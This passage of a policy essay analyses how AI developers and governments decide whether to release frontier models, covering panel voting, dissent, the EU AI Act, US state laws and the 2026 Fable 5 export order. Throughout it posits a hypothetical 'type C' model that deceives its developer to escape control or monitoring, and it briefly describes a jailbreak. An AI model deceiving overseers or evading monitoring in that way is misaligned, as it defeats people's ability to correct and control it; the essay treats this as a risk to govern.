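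Shared errors make the judges about 5,000 times more likely to vote unanimously to release a hazardous system, and adding judges with the same blind spot could not bring that probability below 5%. The invented company could be in an even worse position, because if all five judges followed the result of its assessment, they would unanimously clear type C 90% of the time. A company therefore gains more from judges with different evidence than from more judges. For example, one could examine the training records, another could inspect the model's internal workings, and a third could review what it had done for staff.

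Judges can also become less careful when they know others are judging the same system. The political scientist Scott Sagan described this problem in 2004, in work on security at nuclear sites. If each of the five judges relied on the others and wrongly cleared hazardous systems 40% of the time instead of 10%, a panel that had to be unanimous to clear a system would wrongly clear about 1% of hazardous systems, roughly a thousand times as many as before.

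A rule that lets one approval decide is subject to what Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. They considered a group of well-meaning people who can each take the same action, which affects everyone, and who each act if their own estimate of its value is positive. The action then happens whenever the most optimistic estimate is positive, even if the true value is negative. A larger group is more likely to include someone who is too optimistic.

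A company is more likely to wrongly clear a hazardous model if a team that one reviewer has turned down can ask another. The same problem can arise between companies. If five developers have the same hazardous model and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly clearing it, there is a 41% chance that at least one will release it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position should give weight to the others' views by discussing the question, adjusting their own estimates, or deferring to the group's decision. Suppose a model has a 5% probability of being hazardous, as the example model did after its pass, and one judge approves it while four object. If each judge is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, then by Bayes' rule the votes multiply the odds that the model is hazardous by 9³, or 729. The probability rises to about 97%, so the lone approver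 should conclude that she is probably mistaken.

By the same calculation, if one judge objects and four approve, the probability of a hazard falls to less than 1 in 10,000. But independence matters most in this case, because the four may all have relied on the same flawed test, while the objector noticed the flaw. The company should therefore find out why she objects before it counts her vote. It can do this if it records the reasons for a dissent, as the sample entry does for Reviewer 2.

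Stopping a system calls for a different rule from releasing one, because a short stop usually does little harm and is easy to reverse. If any of five people can stop a system, and each independently misses a real emergency 10% of the time, all five will miss it only 0.001% of the time. There will be more false alarms, but each might take up only an hour's work. Restarting the system should require more than one person's agreement, so that no one can undo the stop alone.

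OpenAI's arrangements for research follow part of this reasoning. IT之家 reports that the switch for halting a model's output is built into the systems that run the models, so research teams don't each have to provide their own. It is less clear who must use it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams together. Unless OpenAI has named one person to act when an alert isn't cleared within the 30-minute limit, each team could wait for the others.

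### Commercial pressure and dissent

Good voting rules can't help much if everyone who votes gains from a release. Suppose the invented company would receive all the benefit of its model but bear only a share s of any harm. After the pass, the expected values to the company alone are

- full release: 0.95 − 10.2s
- restricted deployment: 0.38 − 0.22s.

The company would prefer full release if its share of the harm were below about 5.7%, even though full release is by far the worst option for society. A real company's share could easily be that small in a catastrophe, since its owners can lose no more than the company is worth.

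Selling shares to the public could increase the pressure, because new investors expect a return. KSL puts Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion. According to NDTV Profit, the company warns investors in its filing that it may delay or abandon opportunities for its public purpose. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the dangers and its willingness to pay for safety in the same filing. Neither the warning nor his reading is good evidence of what the company would do when a delay became expensive. Decisions like OpenAI's to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence, though outsiders seldom know all the reasons for them.

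People with the formal power to resist may also be unable to use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Fortune describes a paper arguing that the directors harmed both investors and their own mission, since those who cared about safety lost their seats. But the directors gave the public little evidence for their decision. A board might win more support if it overruled a chief executive over one release and could cite a written objection from its own experts.

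Such a board depends on employees to tell it about problems. Suppose 20 people know about a concealed hazard and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 88%. If fear of losing their jobs lowers each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report falls to 33%.

Employees can come to fear speaking up when they see what happens to a colleague who does. Allan McDonald was the senior representative at the Challenger launch site for Thiokol, a NASA contractor. After he testified that he had opposed the launch, Thiokol moved him to a lesser job. It reinstated him only after members of Congress protested.

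OpenAI faced a dispute about dissent in October 2026, after it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. All three had helped to produce or interpret evidence about risk. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, and Balesni had worked on alignment evaluations. They said they had acted in good faith and within the norms of the time, while the company was still developing its rules for working with outsiders. They asked OpenAI to state clearly what employees may share with outside safety organisations.

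OpenAI rejected their account. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company's statement that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, including a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It published no findings that would let outsiders decide between the two accounts. Even if OpenAI was right, employees who can't tell what the three did wrong may be afraid to make legitimate contacts too. Clear rules would reduce that fear without requiring the company to publish personnel files.

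Both OpenAI and Anthropic have channels for internal complaints. Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected violation of the *Preparedness Framework* and ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Employees need this information to challenge a decision. In March 2026 Anthropic published an update to its policy on reporting violations and preventing retaliation, which gave staff more ways to report and let them ask informally whether something might be a violation. The companies' published rules don't show how often employees use these channels or what happens to those who do.

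Whistleblowing outside the company is a safeguard when internal channels fail, but it can suffer from the unilateralist's curse. If 1,000 employees could each publish dangerous technical details, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly thinking this was justified, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would make that mistake. Requiring everyone to stay silent would prevent this but would also hide real hazards. It would be better to let any employee report, without a manager's permission, to a body that can keep secrets and order a stop. A mistaken report would then usually lead only to an inquiry. That body should not include the person who accepted the risk, and the employee should be able to go to a public authority if the body doesn't respond.

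## What power should outsiders have over the decision?

A public authority that receives a warning from an employee can help only if it has the power to act. Its powers might range from reading the company's reports to ordering a model out of use. The European Union and several American states have written such powers into law. In June 2026 the US government also stepped in twice without a law designed for the purpose.

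### The case for and against

Most of the people a disaster would harm have no part in the decision to release. The invented company would prefer full release if it bore less than about 5.7% of the harm, and courts could in principle correct this by making it pay for all the damage. The economist Steven Shavell argues in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability is weak when the damage exceeds what the company can pay, or when the company is likely to escape a lawsuit, for example because victims can't trace the cause. Liability has the advantage over regulation when the company understands the danger better than a regulator would, and it costs less to run because courts get involved only after harm occurs.

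Shavell's list gives reasons both to regulate advanced AI and to rely on liability. A company worth $1.5 trillion that caused $50 trillion of damage could pay at most 3% of it, too little for liability to change the invented company's preference. But the developer knows far more about its model than any official does, which favors liability over regulation.

Another argument for outside authority is that it can bind competitors, whereas a company that holds back alone loses customers to those that don't. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards.

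One objection to giving outsiders power over the decision is that an official who understands the model less well than its developer may block safe systems and clear dangerous ones. Approval also takes time, so patients and customers have to wait even for systems that are approved. Companies may capture the regulator, so that it serves the industry it oversees. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on a partisan website, relays this complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company. He argues that rules written for companies with many lawyers protect those companies from newcomers, and that nobody has a plan for holding the officials themselves accountable. A government could also use a safety power to punish a company it dislikes.

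The remaining objection is that rivals abroad would ignore the rules. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), President Trump has used the risk of China catching up to argue for milder regulation. The strength of this argument depends on what the rival would do. If a rival would release an equally doubtful model in the company's place, the company's refusal to release changes neither the benefit nor the danger to the world.

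Refusing to release a model can do harm if the rival is less careful. In the example, full release is worth −9.25 when the probability of C is 1% and −29.27 when it is 3%. Suppose the rival's model has the 3% probability, and the rival would release it only if the company held back. Refusing is then worse than full release if the chance that holding back leads to the rival's release is above 9.25/29.27, or about 32%. But if the rival will release its model anyway, holding back still removes one of two dangers. People who appeal to foreign competition therefore need evidence that a domestic release would keep the foreign model out of use, and they rarely offer any.

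### Six powers

Outsiders could have any of six powers, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the outsider can do | What happens if doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| To be told | Read risk assessments and incident reports | The developer decides |
| To inspect | Test the model, read its transcripts, question staff | The developer decides, with more evidence |
| To publish a disagreement | Warn customers, investors and the public | The developer decides, but may pay for ignoring the warning |
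| To delay | Hold up a release for a fixed time | The release goes ahead when the time runs out |
| To forbid | Refuse permission | Whoever has the burden of proof loses |
| To recall | Take a released model out of use | The model stays in use unless the authority acts |

An authority can have a stronger power, such as recalling a model, without having a weaker one, such as inspecting it. It then has to act on rumour or on what the developer chooses to reveal.

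Inspection is more useful than its low place on the list suggests. The invented company's experts put the probability of C between 0.1% and 3%, and restricted deployment is better than refusal if that probability is below about 1.8%. An official with a veto and no new evidence could only side with some experts against the others. Suppose an inspector has a method that detects type C half the time and never raises a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the highest estimate falls from 3% to about 1.5%, and every expert can accept restricted deployment. If she detects C, every expert should want to refuse.

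Delay and recall are useful when the evidence is poor, because a short stop loses little if the model turns out to be safe. Taking a fully released type A model out of use for 19 days would lose about 5% of a year's benefit. But if benefit and harm both build up evenly, stopping beats full release once the probability of a hazard exceeds about 0.1%, whether the stop lasts 19 days or a year, so being short isn't enough to justify a stop. A short stop is better because the authority can learn something before it gives up the rest of the benefit. The authority should therefore have to say what it will find out during the stop, and justify any extension.

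### What the laws allow

The EU's AI Act goes furthest. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk.

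Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself to investigate a systemic risk, or when the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. These are formally "requests", but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a company that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

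Article 93 sets an oddly uneven standard of proof. The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for these harsher measures, since EU institutions have to act proportionately.

In either case the Commission has to act first. The invented company's model has passed its assessment, and the concern about type C rests on judgement. That concern may be serious, but it is hardly substantiated, so the model would probably stay on the market unless the AI Office had a better test of its own. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models placed on the European market, so a developer that uses a dangerous model only inside its own offices in California may not be bound by them.

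California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does cover internal use. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The listed incidents include one close to a confirmed case of type C, in which a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

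But California gave itself no power to stop a release. It can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that breaks its own framework or makes materially misleading statements about risk. A company could honestly publish a framework that tolerated a 3% chance of type C, follow it, and comply with the law.

New York nearly went further. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition of amendments, and the final wording dropped the ban. The final law resembles California's, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It takes effect in January 2027. Lehane lists both laws and Illinois's SB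 315 among the state measures OpenAI has supported, and hopes the states will converge on common safeguards that Congress can later adopt.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, has no legal force. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company could endanger the public by backing out of its voluntary commitments.

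| Arrangement | Strongest outside power | Who must act when doubt remains | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Recall | The Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| California SB 53 | To be told | The developer | The developer's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | To be told | The developer | The developer's own framework |
| White House accord | To inspect, through an auditor | The developer | None that a court can enforce |

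None of these arrangements requires a developer to get an outsider's permission before release. In all of them, release is the default when the verdict is "undetermined".

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was available to the public. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, says that Anthropic had worked with the government beforehand to look for security flaws, and that officials raised no objection to the planned release.

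Three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut both models down for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

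Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

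The U.S. Commerce Department relied on two provisions. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one as a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that a foreign military-intelligence service will use the technology.

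Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that either provision applies. The military-intelligence rule concerns users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered every foreign national. It is also unclear whether anything was exported, because Fable 5 users get answers to their questions without seeing the model's weights or code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

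The government's best reply is that a foreign company could collect huge numbers of answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. The essay's counterexample is object code, the form of a program that computers run. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct the human-readable source from it, but showing it to a foreigner in the United States still doesn't count as an export. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

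Only one side has described the evidence in any detail. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics. It said officials had told it verbally about a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it reviewed a demonstration and found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

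Anthropic has an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, but it had some independent support. HEAL Security reports that more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

The company's strongest point was about the standard of proof. It warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases if regulators applied that standard across the industry. Suppose attackers try 1,000 tricks, each with an independent 0.5% chance of getting one forbidden answer. The chance that at least one works is over 99%. A regulator that treats any success as grounds for recall in effect requires certainty, which no developer can provide. It would do better to ask how much harm the trick enables beyond what other available tools already allow.

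Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who criticised the order as "not based on any formal testing process or agreed-upon thresholds". It also mentions "bad blood" between the government and Anthropic. The government had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to The Decoder, this came after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. This history doesn't prove that the order was retaliation, but outsiders can't rule that out without published evidence. A power meant for safety is much less useful if people suspect it is being used for political reasons.

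Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after shutting the models down. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reports that the company had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government. The order may have exposed a real weakness that Anthropic then fixed, or Anthropic may have made concessions to get the restrictions lifted. The original letter named no test that the models had failed, so no one can check whether they later passed it.

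In its statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair process that is set out in statute and grounded in technical facts.

### Approval by request

Later that month, OpenAI received a request about GPT-5.6, not an order. The Decoder reports that the government "asked" the company to limit the model to a small group of partners, and that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during this preview. The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology. It was probably based on a recent executive order that called for voluntary reviews of new models.

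Lutnick then called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies. Altman told staff that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later and that OpenAI would not prefer this arrangement in the long term. Because Fable 5 was still offline, he had good reason to treat the request as an instruction.

In practice the government had the power to forbid, and OpenAI had to persuade it not to. The Decoder's account mentions no standard that a customer had to meet. A request is also harder to challenge than an order, because a company that agrees to a request has formally made its own choice. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, cited provisions that lawyers could dispute and a court could examine.

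Approving customers protects against misuse but protects very little against a type C model. Both interventions were about cybersecurity, and we can't infer from either how the government would respond to doubts about a model's aims.

### When outside approval is only nominal

An outside authority can have every power on the list and still leave the real decision to the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers on it. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

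The FAA had long allowed manufacturers' employees to do some certification work on its behalf, because it lacked the staff and often the expertise to do it all. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45. The transport department's inspector general later found that the FAA at first handed Boeing 28 of the project's 87 certification plans, and that Boeing had 79 of 91 by November 2016.

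Boeing also changed the software after describing it to the FAA, increasing the most it could move the horizontal tail each time it activated from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers didn't. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements for airlines.

Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA were also in a difficult position, because they were supposed to represent the regulator while Boeing, which had a deadline to meet, paid their salaries. In a survey the company ran in 2016, 39% of them perceived potential undue pressure.

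After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. The agency reminded pilots of an emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft within a day and European regulators followed. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, then grounded it the next day on new evidence. It had waited for proof of danger, as NASA's managers did before the Challenger launch. The other regulators had less information about the design but grounded the aircraft while they were still unsure whether it was safe.

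Delegation had worked well enough for decades, and Congress kept it in its 2020 reforms but gave the FAA stricter control over the employees who do the work. The specific failures were that the FAA reviewed a version that later changed, depended on the company to report the change, and had too few people to notice it independently. AI regulators could easily repeat all three, because developers retrain models often, hold nearly all the information, and can pay far more than a government for anyone who understands it.

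### Evaluators inside the company

One way to reduce this dependence is to give independent experts access to AI companies like that of an employee. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies accept such embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has since begun working with them and that the White House accord advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

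Embedded evaluators with an employee's access could see things that a reviewer of a finished report can't. They could search the transcripts, learn about a training change the week it happens, and ask a junior researcher why a test was dropped. At Boeing, someone in that position might have told the right engineers about the change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

Access gives evaluators only the power to inspect. If the company can end the arrangement when it dislikes a finding, or must approve whatever they publish, they may become as cautious about reporting problems as Boeing's certification staff. Evaluators who work alongside the developers for years may also come to share their assumptions. Rotating evaluators and paying them from a common fund would help. They also need somewhere to send findings, such as a public authority with the power to delay a release when the company ignores a warning.

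Lehane endorsed two bills that California's legislature had passed by September. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence requirements. He also wants companies to notify outside organisations promptly in writing when a model, during development or testing, breaks through those organisations' security and gains access to protected systems or data. The people directly affected would then be told, as well as governments.

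### Agreeing on limits in advance

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the industry to limit how far AI can exceed human abilities and to loosen the limits as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. At each new capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before going further. This puts the burden of proof on the developer before anyone is waiting for a particular product.

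The criteria for passing the first threshold would concern monitorability, meaning how reliably people can observe what a model is doing and why. OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Monitorability is a sensible place to start, because a clean test record is much stronger evidence against hypothesis C if the model can't hide what it is doing.

To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company calls it its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Software first cuts a text into N fragments, and the model gives each actual fragment a probability pᵢ based on the ones before it. Then

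perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

If every fragment gets a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8. A lower number means better prediction.

Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute within one company, but it is difficult to compare between companies. Suppose one developer's software splits a text into 1,000 fragments and another's splits it into 1,500, and both models give the whole text the same probability. If the first model's perplexity is 8, the second's is 8^(1000/1500), or 4, even though both predict the text equally well. Measuring per character would solve this problem if everyone used the same text and nobody trained on it.

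InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold. OpenAI has published its own models' perplexity over time, but the figures come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

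The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that interpreting such standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". If developers make these judgments themselves, outsiders will be informed but gain no other power. OpenAI isn't opposed to giving outsiders more power, since Lehane had already called for mandatory federal rules with independent assessment.

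Amodei's plan is more specific about enforcement. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the most advanced models, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the government could block those it judged unsafe. Developers would have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as the risks of releasing them, which would close the gap in the European law. Companies could not train or deploy more capable models unless their safeguards had kept up.

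Anthropic's CEO also proposes that a new frontier model wait 60 to 90 days before it helps to build its successors. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes him comparing the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying a wait of only 14 days, though it has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

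The value of a waiting period depends on what people do with it. Suppose the invented company couldn't use its model at all during a 90-day wait, which is stricter than what Amodei proposes, and so lost a quarter of the year's payoff. If it spent the time on the new test that detects C 90% of the time, the expected value would rise from 0.16 to about 0.24. If it repeated its old assessment, which type C would probably pass again, it would learn almost nothing and the expected value would fall to about 0.12. A law that sets the length of the wait should also specify what has to happen before it ends.

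Le Pogam thinks the plan gives officials too much power, while Common Dreams reports that some safety experts think it would not stop the most dangerous advances. Common Dreams also reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright. In terms of the example, banning such a system means assuming that the probability of C is too high for any use of it and that no foreseeable test could lower that probability enough.

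Congress hasn't yet given any federal body the powers that Amodei describes. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, though the White House may resist. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. According to InfoCom, companies would remain liable for the harm they cause even if they had followed every rule. A developer that knew of a danger its regulator had missed would still have a financial reason to act on it, at least if the harm were small enough for the developer to pay for.
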